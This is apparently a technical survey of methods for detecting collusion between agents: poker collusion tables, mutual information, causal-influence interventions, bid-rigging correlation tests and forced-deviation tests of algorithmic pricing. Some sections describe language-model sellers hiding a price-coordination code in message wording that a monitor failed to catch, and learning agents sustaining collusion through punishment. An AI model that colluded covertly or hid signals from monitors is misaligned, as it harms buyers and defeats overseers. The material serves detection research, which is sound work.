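| Strong | 1,000,000 | Marginal impact | 2nd (109.2) | 3rd (45.4) |
| Intermediate | 1,000,000 | Total impact | 1st (89.0) | 4th (30.6) |
| Intermediate | 1,000,000 | Marginal impact | 2nd (110.7) | 3rd (41.7) |
| Intermediate | 100,000 | Total impact | 1st (87.7) | 4th (31.4) |
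| Intermediate | 100,000 | Marginal impact | 1st (73.0) | 3rd (29.6) |

Detecting the weak colluders is more impressive, because they lost money overall and their winnings would not have exposed them. When Mazrooei ranked pairs by combined winnings, the weak colluders came 11th, behind nine pairs of strong agents who were not colluding with each other.

The 95% confidence interval for every score in the full experiment was about ±15 mbb. This is narrow enough to distinguish the strong colluders from the other pairs, but the weak colluders are harder to distinguish. With the intermediate value function, the weak pair's total impact was only 17 mbb above that of the fifth pair, a strong defender and a strong honest player. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the interval for the difference is about ±21 mbb, so the order of these two pairs could be due to chance.

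Mazrooei and colleagues estimated that about 90,000 hands per trio would be enough to place the strong colluders in the top four, and the rerun with 100,000 supports this. They compare that number with the 400,000 hands that professional online players often play in a year. But each pair's score in the rerun still came from 12 trios, or 1.2 million hands with both partners at the table, which would take two professionals three years even if they always played together.

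The rerun also lowered the marginal scores of all four leading pairs, in one case from 124 to 39, while their total impact scores hardly changed. The rerun used a tenth of the hands, which should widen the interval to about ±47, but that isn't enough to explain a drop of 85. Mazrooei and colleagues do not discuss the drop. Total impact looks like the safer score for small samples.

### The accidental colluders

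The same two pairs of accidental colluders take the other two places in the top four in all six rankings. One pair consists of the strong and the weak agent that favour the player on their right. At a three-player table, one of them always favours the other, who favours the third player. This pair had the highest marginal impact under both value functions in the full experiment (119.6 and 123.8), although Mazrooei reports that the two jointly lost 29 mbb per hand when they played together. With the strong value function, 82 of the 119.6 came from help between the two, which the marginal score adds to the total impact.

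Mazrooei also tested a *minimum impact score*, which is the smaller of the two partners' contributions to their joint payoff. This pair ranked 78th on that score because one partner contributed so little, but the strong colluders still ranked first and the weak ones third. An auditor who wants to find mutual arrangements should at least compute this score alongside the other two.

The second pair, which ranked second on minimum impact, combines the strong agent that favours the player on its left with the strong agent that favours the player on its right. In one seating order both favour the outsider, and in the other they favour each other, using the same kind of strategy as the real colluders. Records of hands where they favour each other contain little to distinguish them from real collusion, and under a definition that ignores intention there may be no difference. Human investigators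 might distinguish the pairs by checking whether the agents behave the same way with other neighbours, since the real colluders play honestly unless their partner is present.

### The value function as a reference policy

Mazrooei and colleagues conclude that their method is robust to the choice of value function, but the two they compared both come from competent CFR strategies. In the thesis, Mazrooei also tried a cruder function that assumes everyone will call for the rest of the hand, whatever their cards. With that function, both the total and the marginal impact scores ranked the wrong pair first in two matches of three strong agents, and the marginal score ranked the real colluders last.

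In a test with three honest agents, the always-call function gave effects of between −359 and +572 mbb per hand, whereas the function based on a CFR strategy gave effects no larger than about 1.5 in a similar match. The always-call rows still added up to roughly what each seat normally wins, but the division among the agents was mostly an artefact of how badly the function predicted their play.

The mathematical guarantee behind the method covers only the totals. Kim and Sandholm (2026) explain in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* that subtracting luck from a player's winnings gives the right answer on average for any value function, provided that the auditor fixes it in advance. No such guarantee covers the individual entries of a collusion table. These entries measure how each agent's actions compare with the value function's predictions,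 so the value function serves as a reference policy.

In the pricing example with the buyer as a player, the three payoffs in each round add up to 4, the product's value to the buyer. Suppose the value function is based on both sellers charging 2, and we enter their simultaneous choices one at a time. When the first seller charges 3, it loses 1 and the second gains 1. When the second also charges 3, the first gains 1.5, the second loses 0.5 and the buyer loses 1. The sellers' total impact is +1, equal to the buyer's loss. Reversing the order would swap the sellers' individual effects but leave the score unchanged. If the value function is instead based on both sellers charging 3, neither choice has any effect, so every entry is zero.

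The same problem arises in any game. If a value function predicts the agents' actual play perfectly, the changes at each agent's actions average out to zero, whether or not anyone is colluding. The auditor therefore needs a function that predicts honest play well and collusive play badly. Mazrooei's thesis proposes, but does not test, learning the value function from past games of the population under investigation and choosing the version that makes the table's entries vary least. If colluders supplied many of those games, the function could learn to predict collusive play well too, which counts against the proposal.

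Kim and Sandholm found another danger in fitting a value function to the same data it is used to evaluate. They took 10,000 hands from an experiment with the poker program Pluribus and adjusted a very flexible value function until the players' estimated results varied as little as possible. Every player's estimated win rate then exceeded 2,000 mbb per hand, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. By adjusting the function in other ways, they could conclude with equally high statistical significance that a player had won or that the same player had lost. They tested win rates, not collusion, but an auditor who could adjust the function this freely could presumably make almost any pair of players appear to collude. Their advice to choose the value function before looking at the data applies at least as strongly to detecting collusion.

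### Why the output is a ranking

A confidence interval shows how precisely the auditor has measured a score, but not whether collusion caused it. To test a score for significance, the auditor would have to know what honest pairs score, which depends on the value function and on how the agents play. The honest player and the defender in fifth place did not collude, but they scored 13.3 with the intermediate function. With enough hands, a score like that would differ significantly from zero, but it would not be evidence of collusion. An auditor who tests 91 pairs must also correct for the number of tests, and the same problem arises with larger groups.

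A ranking avoids some of these difficulties because it compares pairs with each other. It works well if most pairs are honest and the value function misjudges them all to a similar degree, but some pair will rank first even if no one is colluding. Mazrooei and colleagues therefore also look at the distribution of scores, in which only the top four pairs stand apart from the rest.

The method also requires the auditor to know the rules and the log to include the private cards, since the value function takes the full state of the hand as input. Partners must play together often enough for their averages to stabilize. The formula for C(j, k) would still work in a game that is not zero-sum, but a pair's gain would not imply a loss for anyone else, so the auditor would have to look for victims separately.

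The results with synthetic colluders show that collusion can be detected from the table when the value function fits honest play. They are weaker evidence of how well the method would work against people, because the synthetic colluders were trained to maximise nearly the same joint payoff that the total impact score measures, colluded in every hand they shared, and made no attempt to hide it. If the strong colluders had colluded in only one hand in ten, their average score would have dropped to around 10, well inside the range of honest pairs. Colluders too unskilled to profit are also hard to detect. When Mazrooei repeated the experiment with weak agents that could only tell good cards from bad, none of the scores detected the colluders, who lost a combined 19 mbb per hand. Under a definition based on returns, there was arguably little collusion to detect.

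### Later developments

The most useful advances since 2013 have come from research on measuring skill. Burch and colleagues extended the correction for luck to the players' own random choices. Good poker players randomise, so part of an action's effect on the table is due to chance. If the auditor knows a player's policy, it can average over all the actions the player might have taken. In no-limit poker, this technique can reduce the number of hands needed for a statistical conclusion by more than a factor of ten. An auditor of software agents could apply it to a collusion table by replacing Vⱼ(ha) with its average over the actions that agent k's policy allowed at h. This would help most with pairs that have played relatively few hands together.

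Kim and Sandholm also track the uncertainty of each value-function estimate and give hands with uncertain estimates less weight. In the Pluribus data, this reduced the number of hands needed by up to 43.0%, at the risk of some bias. Investigators could use the same information to see when a high score in a collusion table depends mainly on hands with unreliable value estimates.

Direct tests of collusion tables seem to have stopped with the poker experiments. There appear to be no published trials on human players with known colluders or on language model agents. *Deviate or Not* (2024) cites the poker work but addresses a different problem, which is learning which agents form coalitions by using games chosen for the purpose. Other researchers have used mutual information to look for collusion in poker. *Colosseum* measures coalition advantage, which does not attribute effects on other agents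 to individual actions.

Researchers have also screened pairs of real players without using value functions. In *Collusion Detection in Team-Based Multiplayer Games*, Greige, De Mesentier Silva and colleagues (2022) studied a commercial game in which 20 teams fight until one is left. Their larger dataset covered 113,060 matches and 173,603 players over three days. The game's designers had identified fewer than 100 colluders, too few to train a classifier. The researchers therefore described each pair of opponents by features such as how close together they started and finished, and whether they had also played as teammates. They then used an algorithm that isolates unusual cases to pick out pairs for the designers to investigate.

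These features are much easier to collect than a value for every state of a fast-moving game, but they are less direct evidence of collusion. Two strong teams will often finish near each other at the top without any arrangement. Greige and colleagues calculate a probability of only 0.00094 that two random teams would finish one rank apart in the top ten in three matches out of five. That calculation treats every finishing order as equally likely, which it isn't when some teams are better than others. A collusion table can in principle distinguish teams that helped each other from teams that both did well, but only with a credible estimate of how honest players would have fared.

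## Measuring dependence between agents' actions

Measures of statistical dependence require only a record of each agent's actions in each round, whereas comparing returns requires payoffs and a collusion table requires a value function that fits honest play. If two agents coordinate, one agent's actions will often help an auditor predict the other's. But agents also have many innocent reasons to act alike.

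### Mutual information

*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one agent's action reduces uncertainty about another's. For actions X and Y, it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of actions, p(x, y) is the probability that the agents play x and y in the same round, and p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities of each action on its own. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. Mutual information is zero if and only if the actions are independent.

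Suppose A plays rock, paper or scissors uniformly at random. B copies A's move with probability q and otherwise plays uniformly at random. If q is 0.5, B matches A two times in three. Each of the three matching pairs then has a probability of 2/9, twice what independent play would give, and each of the six other pairs has a probability of 1/18, or half. The base-2 logarithms of these ratios are +1 and −1, and the mutual information is their average weighted by probability, 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 bit. The mutual information is 0 bits if q is 0, 0.014 bits if q is 0.1, and 1.585 bits if q is 1, because A's move then determines B's.

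Each player's own moves stay uniformly random whatever the value of q. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a test of one agent's actions alone can miss collusion that appears only in the joint distribution.

Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, propose mutual information between agents' actions as a sign of collusion that does not depend on the game. They report that it detects varying levels of collusion in repeated simultaneous games such as iterated rock-paper-scissors, and that an extension works in partially observable sequential games such as poker.

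Rock-paper-scissors suits this measurement because players move simultaneously and do best by being unpredictable, so honest players' moves should be almost independent. In poker, players see earlier bets and ought to respond to them. Suppose P raises half the time, and an honest opponent folds after 50% of P's raises but only 20% of P's other actions. The mutual information between their actions is 0.07 bits, five times the figure for the partner who copies one move in ten. A poker detector therefore has to compare pairs with an honest level of dependence above zero, which is another kind of reference policy.

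Mutual information also does not indicate who benefits. Suppose three people play rock-paper-scissors and each stakes one chip per round. If exactly two different moves appear, the players with the winning move split the three chips. Otherwise, everyone takes their chip back. If players A and B coordinate on the same uniformly random move each round, their moves share 1.585 bits of mutual information, and the third player gains a third of a chip per round on average. If they coordinate on two different random moves instead, their moves share only 0.585 bits, and the third player loses a sixth of a chip per round on average. The arrangement that harms the third player has the lower mutual information, so an auditor also needs payoffs to tell which dependence is harmful.

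### Estimating it from a log

An auditor has to estimate the probabilities from a finite log, and chance patterns push the estimate upwards. For two independent players with k and m actions, the average estimate after N rounds is about

(k − 1)(m − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits,

which is 2.885/N for rock-paper-scissors. After 100 rounds, it is 0.029 bits, twice the true value for the partner who copies one move in ten.

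The auditor therefore needs a threshold above zero. For independent play, 2N ln 2 times the estimate approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (k − 1)(m − 1) degrees of freedom. In rock-paper-scissors, the estimate for honest players therefore exceeds 6.84/N bits about 5% of the time. With that threshold, an auditor who wants an 80% chance of detection needs roughly 25 rounds if B copies half of A's moves, but about 600 if B copies a tenth of them. The auditor can also find a threshold by shuffling one player's moves many times and recomputing the estimate after each shuffle.

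Both approaches assume that rounds are independent, which is rarely true of learning agents. For example, the grim-trigger sellers cannot see each other's prices, and both switch from 3 to 2 after the first round without a buyer. If this happens in the tenth round, a log of 1,000 rounds has a mutual information of 0.08 bits, about 29 times the 5% threshold for two prices. But the sellers changed price together only once in this log, and two honest sellers who responded once to the same tax cut would produce an identical log.

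Slow changes in price can also make independent sellers look dependent. Suppose two sellers each switch their price between 2 and 3 independently, with a probability of 2% per round. Their prices stay the same for long stretches, which overlap by chance, so 1,000 rounds contain about as much evidence as 41 independent ones. A test that treats every round as independent would flag this independent pair roughly two times in three, instead of the intended one time in twenty. Shifting one seller's whole record in time gives a better threshold than shuffling individual rounds, because it preserves each seller's pricing patterns. It still assumes that those patterns did not change during the log.

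### Causal influence

Mutual information is symmetric, so it does not show whether agent A responds to agent B, B responds to A, or both respond to something else. An auditor who can run the agents' policies can check this by changing one agent's action and computing how the other would respond.

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed a measure of this kind as a training reward. Suppose agent k plays a, and agent j, whose view of the game is s, can respond to it. They first average j's action probabilities over the actions that k might have taken:

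p(b | s) = Σ p(b | a′, s) p(a′ | s),

where b is an action of j and the sum runs over k's possible actions a′. This is what j would do on average if it did not know what k had done. The causal influence of a is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, from this average to j's actual response:

c(a) = Σ p(b | a, s) log₂ [p(b | a, s) / p(b | s)],

where the sum runs over j's actions. In the rock-paper-scissors example with q = 0.5, if B can see A's move, then after A plays rock B's probabilities are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, compared with an average of 1/3 each. The influence is 1/3 bit, the same as the mutual information.

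This holds in general once we average c(a) over k's own choices, weighting each action a by p(a | s). The product p(a | s) p(b | a, s) is the joint probability p(a, b | s), and the fraction inside the logarithm equals p(a, b | s) / (p(a | s) p(b | s)), so the average is the mutual information between the two agents' actions for a given value of s. The equality requires s to contain everything that affects both agents. If they also respond to a public report that s leaves out, their actions will share information in the logged data even when changing k's action would have no effect on j.

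The main advantage of intervening is that it can distinguish these cases. For the same reason, it would miss two agents that fixed their moves before the game started, because their actions would have high mutual information but neither agent would influence the other during play.

High influence is not by itself evidence of collusion. Jaques and colleagues rewarded agents for it in Cleanup and in Harvest, another apple-gathering game, and found that the group's total reward was higher than with standard training. In one Cleanup run, an agent trained this way moved only when it was going after an apple, so a neighbour could tell from its movements that there was an apple outside the neighbour's own field of view. This is a kind of code, but it helped the neighbour find food. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that agents may also influence each other in uncooperative ways.

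### When rarely used actions hide influence

Because the average weights each action by how often the agent takes it, a strong response to a rare action hardly affects the total. In the pricing example, suppose seller B has just charged 3. It charges 2 next round if it believes A undercut it, and 3 otherwise. If B cannot see A's price, it treats any round in which it sold nothing as an undercut. The table shows the mutual information between A's price and B's next price, in bits.

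| How often A charges 2 | B sees A's price | B sees only its own sales |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 5% of rounds | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 1% of rounds | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

B's policy is the same in every row, yet the measured influence falls to zero as A stops undercutting. Hiding prices reduces it further, because B sometimes responds to a missing buyer rather than to A. The influence of individual actions is more informative than the average influence. If A undercuts in 1% of rounds and B sees the price, each undercut has an influence of 6.6 bits.

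The auditor can remedy this by choosing A's actions at random, with equal probability. This corresponds to the first row of the table, whatever A normally does. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2023) uses interventions of this type to train cooperative agents. It sets an action to a fixed value or draws it from a uniform distribution, then measures the effect on another agent's next state. According to one of the paper's results, if an influence exists under one intervention that gives every action some probability, it exists under any other that does so, though the amount of influence depends on the probabilities.

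Du and colleagues also point out that influence depends on the situation. A robot's movements matter to another robot in its path, but not to one on the far side of the room. An auditor who averages over all situations can therefore underestimate influence, just as when averaging over rare actions. In poker, a player can influence its partner only while both are still in the hand.

Uniform interventions show how agents would respond, which may differ from what happened in the log. They also require access to the policies. Jaques and colleagues show that an agent without this access can learn a model that predicts the others' actions, and an auditor could train one from a log. But if A almost never undercut in the logged rounds, a model of B would have little data for predicting how B responds to an undercut.

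### Comparing a partner with an outsider

Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, uses interventions to look for collusion between language models. The auditor takes a prompt that an agent received during the original run, paraphrases another agent's message within it, and sends the edited prompt to a fresh copy of the model. If the agent's action depends on a code hidden in the wording, it should change. The auditor then repeats the test with an outsider, which is the same model with the same role and public history but none of the partner's private instructions or notes.

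The change in action is the total variation distance between the agent's responses to the two versions, where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. The score is the partner's distance minus the outsider's. Like mutual information, this distance is biased upward in small samples. For example, an agent that picks one of two actions at random, sampled four times under each wording, shows an average distance of 0.27 even if the wording has no effect. Denamganaï estimates the bias by comparing two sets of responses to the unchanged message, then subtracts it.

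The experiment used a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers, all running on DeepSeek v4-flash. In some markets, the first letter of one seller's message told a partner whether to keep or lower its price. The score was 0.59 with this code alone, 0.48 when the seller also openly stated an intention that agreed with the code, and 0.53 when the stated intention did not agree with it. All three 95% intervals lay above 0.29. Without a code, the scores were between −0.10 and −0.01. A monitor that read only that seller's messages flagged none of the 50 markets, and one that read every seller's messages flagged nine of the ten markets without collusion.

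The outsider is a good reference because it shows how an uninvolved agent would respond to the same words. But the partners were explicitly told to use a simple code and did not know about the test, so the experiment is fairly easy. Denamganaï notes that the method cannot detect a code carried by a message's meaning, because rewording preserves the meaning. It also cannot detect sellers who collude because they share a bonus but whose messages stay neutral.

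### Shared information

Suppose two honest sellers see a public forecast each morning of either high or low demand, with equal probability. They charge 3 when the forecast is high and 2 when it is low, but each reverses this rule one day in ten, independently of the other. Their prices match on 82% of days, and the mutual information between them is 0.32 bits. This is almost as much as between the moves of two rock-paper-scissors players when one copies half of the other's moves.

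*Conditional mutual information* is what remains once the auditor takes specified common information into account:

I(X; Y | Z) = Σ p(z) I(X; Y | Z = z).

The auditor computes the mutual information separately for each value of Z, here days with high reports and days with low reports, and averages the results. For the two sellers the average is zero, because their departures from the rule are independent.

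If the log leaves out something that both agents saw, Z cannot include it, and the honest pair will still look suspicious. Each additional value of Z also leaves fewer rounds for each estimate, which increases the upward bias. In rock-paper-scissors, conditioning on both players' previous moves creates nine cases and raises the bias from 2.885/N to about 26/N bits.

Conditioning on too much information can hide collusion. In a joint policy, each agent chooses according to its own history, so once the auditor conditions on both histories, the two choices are independent whether or not the agents are colluding, unless the agents share a source of information that the histories omit. Even conditioning on the public report alone can hide collusion. If the two sellers had secretly agreed to charge 3 after every high report, it would remove the dependence that their agreement created. The auditor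 should condition on what honest sellers would respond to, such as costs and demand. But honest sellers also respond to each other's past prices, so deciding what to condition on is partly a judgement about how competing sellers behave.

Conditioning on a result of the agents' actions can create dependence between those actions. If two sellers each set a price of 2 or 3 by independent coin tosses and the auditor looks only at rounds with an average price of 2.5, each seller's price determines the other's. An auditor who conditions on a market price index could make this mistake if the index includes the suspects' own prices.

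The same reasoning gives a test for cheating at poker. A player who keeps to the rules acts only on its own cards and the public history. Given these, its action should contain no further information about another player's hidden cards. If it does, the player may have learned about those cards some other way. In practice, no log contains enough identical hands to test this exactly. The auditor would have to group similar hands, and differences within a group could produce false alarms.

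### The Bajari–Ye test

Economists use a similar approach to look for bid rigging. In *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion* (2003), Patrick Bajari and Lixin Ye consider sealed-bid auctions for contracts, in which a firm's costs depend partly on public facts, such as its distance from the work site, and partly on private circumstances. If these private circumstances are independent across firms and the firms compete, their bids should be independent once the auditor accounts for the public facts.

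The test has three steps. The auditor first fits a regression that predicts each firm's bid from the public facts. The difference between the actual and the predicted bid is the residual. For each pair of firms, the auditor then computes the correlation r between their residuals in the auctions where both bid. Finally, the auditor checks whether r differs significantly from zero, using the fact that

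½ ln [(1 + r) / (1 − r)] × √(N − 3)

approximately follows a standard normal distribution if N residuals from each firm are independent of the other's. A correlation of 0.4 over 28 auctions gives 2.12, which is just significant at the 5% level.

Bajari and Ye combine this with a test of exchangeability, the requirement that bids depend on firms' circumstances and not on their identities. If two competing firms swapped locations and all other relevant circumstances, they should also swap bidding behaviour.

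The independence test needs only bids and public data, not an estimate of the competitive price. It also suits bids better than the basic version of mutual information, which requires the auditor to sort continuous amounts into categories. But correlation measures only linear relationships, and an unrecorded cost that two firms share, such as a common supplier's price, can make their residuals correlate without any agreement. With 39 bidders, there are also 741 pairs to test, so a 5% test would flag about 37 even if every pair were independent.

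### How dependent honest agents are

Xu and colleagues measured residual correlations between language-model agents that had no arrangement with each other. Twenty models from nineteen developers bid in simulated auctions under three prompts each, for 200 rounds at each of five settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. This produced 60 pairs of agents running on the same model and 1,710 pairs running on different models. Each auction had six features that an auditor could use to predict bids. The table gives the average correlations at a temperature of 0.3.

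| What the auditor accounts for | Same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Two features | +0.110 | +0.023 |
| All six features | +0.059 | +0.000 |
| All six, with squares and interactions, predicting held-out rounds | +0.053 | +0.0001 |

About half the correlation that the first auditor found between agents on the same model came from information the auditor had left out of the analysis. The rest remained in the strictest analysis, with a 95% interval of 0.030 to 0.078. Two companies that buy the same model can therefore make slightly dependent bids without knowing it.

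The evidence for this is limited to a narrow range of settings. Under the strictest analysis, the interval excluded zero only at temperature 0.3. The estimate was higher at temperature 0 (+0.070), but its interval included zero, and estimates at 1.0 and above were close to zero. At 0.3, averages for individual developers ranged from −0.05 to +0.17. The effect is also small. If the residuals are jointly normal, a correlation of 0.053 corresponds to about 0.002 bits, and an auditor would need about 2,800 rounds to have an 80% chance of detecting it in a single pair.

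Xu and colleagues found far more dependence in a real market. On the Ethereum blockchain, firms called builders assemble blocks of transactions and bid to have their block added to the chain. The data covered 24 days, 39 builders and 77,684 bids. To keep false alarms to 5% of honest pairs, an auditor must set the threshold at the correlation that only 5% of those pairs exceed. This threshold was +0.81 after the researchers removed pairs they could identify as belonging to one operator, and +0.50 after they also removed pairs that submitted bids at nearly the same time. These values are 20 to 32 times the threshold that would be enough if honest bids were independent and only sampling error produced correlation.

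Analysing more auctions gives a more precise measure of each pair's dependence, but it does not make honest pairs less dependent. For the 55 pairs with at least 3,000 auctions in common, the researchers varied the number of auctions analysed by a factor of thirty. As the number increased, the correlation expected from chance alone fell from 0.153 to 0.028, while the observed 95th percentile fell only from 0.910 to 0.893.

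One reason for the high correlations is that an operator may lawfully run several bidding identities. Five pairs of identities, each pair belonging to a single operator, had correlations of up to 0.992 and almost never outbid each other, which looks very much like collusion.

The thresholds could be too high or too low. Nobody has verified that the remaining pairs are honest, and if some are colluding, +0.81 is too high for an honest population. The lower value assumes that builders who submit at the same time share infrastructure, and it is too low if some of them are real competitors. The builders also do not run language models, so neither set of results shows how much language-model bidders' actions would depend on one another in a real market.

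Because dependence does not distinguish collusion from common ownership in this market, Xu and colleagues suggest using it to count independent decision-makers. Residual correlation ranked a known same-operator pair above another pair 95% of the time, although the known pairs came from only six operators and the 95% interval ran from 75% to 99%. In one day's data, grouping identities by ownership label reduced 40 identities to 23 operators. The Herfindahl index, a measure of concentration equal to the sum of squared market shares, rose from 0.066 to 0.228, which is like going from about fifteen equal-sized bidders to between four and five. A regulator could use the count to assess how much competition is possible, but not whether the remaining bidders compete.

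### Collusion without dependence

Two sellers who always charge 3 have a collusion index of 1 and a mutual information of zero. Mutual information cannot exceed the uncertainty in either agent's action, and a price that never changes has no uncertainty. If each seller charges another price in 1% of rounds, mutual information is still at most 0.08 bits. Correlation is undefined when either price is constant. These are serious weaknesses because stable high prices are a natural outcome of successful collusion.

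Records from when the agents were still learning may help. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) studies learning agents in a prisoner's dilemma and proves that if their actions are entirely uncorrelated in the long run, they never come to see collusion as optimal. The pricing example shows why. Suppose a program compares its average profit at each price. If its rival charges 3 with probability p regardless of what the program does, the program averages 1.5p at 3 and 1 + p at 2, so 2 always looks better. The price of 3 can look better only if the rival tends to charge 3 in the same rounds as the program. For example, if the rival charges 3 in 90% of the rounds when the program does and in 20% of the others, the program averages 1.35 at 3 and 1.2 at 2.

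This does not contradict the case of the two constant sellers, because a program that has only ever charged 3 gives an auditor no other price to compare. The auditor still cannot rely on counting how often prices match. *The Illusion of Collusion* gives two histories with the same number of matching actions, one competitive and one collusive. Competing sellers match at 2, so the auditor needs to know which actions matched and what the agents did in the other rounds.

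A forced deviation can reveal threats that do not appear in the log, but agents can collude without influencing each other. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (2021) shows that pricing algorithms can learn reward and punishment schemes that do not depend on the rival's actions. High prices are stable because each algorithm punishes itself for cutting its price. For example, a program that cuts its price might then keep it low for several rounds and lose more than it gained, while its rival keeps charging 3.

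## Testing whether agents punish deviations

Two sellers in the pricing example may keep charging 3 because undercutting would bring retaliation. An auditor cannot tell whether this is the reason from a log of steady high prices, so they have to find rounds in which a seller undercut, or force an agent to undercut.

### How a threat sustains high prices

A threat deters undercutting if the later loss is at least as large as the immediate gain. When the sellers can see each other's prices, an undercutter earns 2 instead of 1.5, a gain of 0.5. Suppose that both sellers then charge 2 for a fixed number of rounds before returning to 3. Each of those rounds costs the undercutter 0.5. One round is never enough, because a later loss of 0.5 counts for less than an immediate gain of 0.5. Two rounds cost 0.5(δ + δ²), which covers the gain if the discount factor δ is at least about 0.62. With δ at 0.9,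 they cost 0.86, which is more than the undercutter gained.

Dilip Abreu gave this idea a general form in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (1988). His *simple penal code* for two sellers consists of three paths of play: a normal path and one punishment path for each seller. The sellers follow the normal path until exactly one of them deviates, and then they start that seller's punishment path. If one seller deviates during a punishment, the sellers start the deviator's punishment path from the beginning. They ignore simultaneous deviations. The arrangement counts as a penal code only if no seller could gain by deviating after any history, including histories that never occur. For every seller, path and round, this means that

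gain from the best deviation ≤ δ × (value of staying on the current path − value of the punishment path),

where both values run from the round after the deviation.

In the pricing example, neither seller wants to abandon the punishment, because charging 2 is the best reply to a rival who charges 2. A harsher punishment might require both sellers to price below cost for a while, and they would comply only because refusing would restart it.

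### Forcing a deviation

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used a forced deviation to show that Q-learning sellers learn to threaten punishment for deviations. The sellers offer differentiated products, so the cheaper one attracts more customers but not all of them. They consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating, and this result held when costs, demand and the number of sellers were varied.

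In *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, Sivachandran and Paleja trained two sellers in the same market. Each seller chose one of 15 prices based on both sellers' previous prices, with δ = 0.95. The market's Nash price is about 1.47 and its monopoly price is about 1.92. Over twenty runs, the sellers' average prices were 1.81 and 1.82, and the collusion index was 0.88.

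The test itself has four steps:

1. Stop the learning, and let the sellers play until their prices settle.
2. Make one seller cut its price for a round, then hand control back to its policy.
3. Run a second copy from the same point without the cut.
4. Compare the rival's prices in the two copies over the following rounds.

Calvano and colleagues found a limited phase of punishment, followed by a gradual return to high prices. When Sivachandran and Paleja repeated the test, the rival responded to the price cut by lowering its own price, and both sellers' prices recovered within a few rounds.

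The auditor should also compute whether the price cut was profitable, because a drop in the rival's price does not by itself show that a threat holds the price up. The table shows this calculation for the pricing example with visible prices and δ at 0.9, when both sellers follow the same policy. A seller who never undercuts has a return of 15.

| Policy of both sellers | Prices after the undercut (undercutter first) | Undercutter's return |
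|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 2-2 forever | 11.0 |
| Two rounds of punishment | 2-2 twice, then 3-3 | 14.6 |
| Tit-for-tat (copy the rival's last price) | 3-2, 2-3, 3-2 and so on | 10.5 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift (3 if both prices matched, otherwise 2) | 2-2 once, then 3-3 | 15.05 |
| Always 3 | 3-3 | 15.5 |

Under win-stay, lose-shift, the rival clearly retaliates against the undercut and prices recover, but the undercut was still slightly profitable. Grim trigger threatens a severe punishment, but prices never recover, so an auditor who looks for a temporary dip would miss the punishment.

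These differences matter because learning programs adopt several of these policies. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied Q-learning programs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Pairs that stayed together throughout training often learned tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift, and rarely learned grim trigger. Some pairs learned to cooperate only after a round in which both defected, which produces cooperation half the time. When the programs changed partners within larger groups, that last policy disappeared and grim trigger became common.

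### Price wars without a deviation

When sellers can't see each other's actions, they also punish each other by mistake. In Edward Green and Robert Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), firms observe the market price but not each other's output, so a low price may mean that a rival has sold too much or merely that demand was weak. If the firms ignored low prices, each could safely cheat. They therefore answer every sufficiently low price with a price war of limited length, even though no firm has had a reason to cheat.

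The same logic applies to the pricing example with hidden prices, where no buyer comes in one round in ten. Under grim trigger, the agreement was worth about 2.4 more to each seller than competition. Suppose instead that a blank round leads to two rounds at 2, after which both sellers return to 3. With δ at 0.9, two rounds are just enough to deter undercutting, and one is not. The agreement is now worth

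0.45 / (1 − 0.9δ − 0.1δ³) ≈ 3.8

more than competition. The sellers spend ten rounds at 3 on average and then two at 2, so one round in six belongs to a price war, although neither seller ever undercuts.

In *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021) placed Q-learning programs in a market adapted from Green and Porter's. Given enough time to learn, the programs colluded. They started price wars when prices were low, whether because of a deviation or weak demand. The wars were harshest at the start and then faded.

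Sivachandran and Paleja describe a version in which the price is 290 or 310, with equal probability, minus the two firms' total output. If each firm produces 75, which maximises their expected joint profit, the price is 140 or 160. If one firm produces 95 instead, the price is 120 or 140. A price of 140 therefore doesn't show whether either firm deviated. In their experiments, hiding the firms' outputs in this way reduced collusion but did not eliminate it.

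Theory also gives a reason to expect collusion to survive noise. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, study players who test their beliefs about each other against noisy observations and experiment less when they are earning more. In a market where firms choose quantities, every outcome that persists in the long run gives each firm more than its competitive profit, provided the firms are patient enough, remember enough and receive accurate enough signals. This result holds for their learning rule with suitable settings, and Q-learning works differently.

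A price war in a log is therefore weak evidence that somebody broke an agreement, and it doesn't show that the sellers are competing. Noise also complicates the forced-deviation test. In the pricing example, the rival charges 2 after every forced undercut, but it also charges 2 after a tenth of the rounds in which nobody undercut. A single trial therefore proves little, but three price cuts in three trials would happen by chance only once in a thousand times.

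### A minimum reaction to defection

An auditor who has an agent's policy can also compare the agent's action distribution after its rival cooperates with its distribution after the rival defects. Sivachandran and Paleja prove that under a penal code the total variation distance between the two cannot be arbitrarily small.

Suppose agent j punishes agent i. Let L be i's loss from the punishment, which is the value to i of the normal path minus that of the punishment path, both counted from the round after the deviation. Let R be the payoff range, the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs in a round, and let D be the distance between j's two distributions.

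After deviating, i could return to its normal actions while j punishes. Since i's actions on the punishment path are a best response to j's, returning to normal can't leave i better off than following that path. So i loses at least L compared with the normal path. Since i's actions are the same in both cases, the whole loss must come from the change in j's actions.

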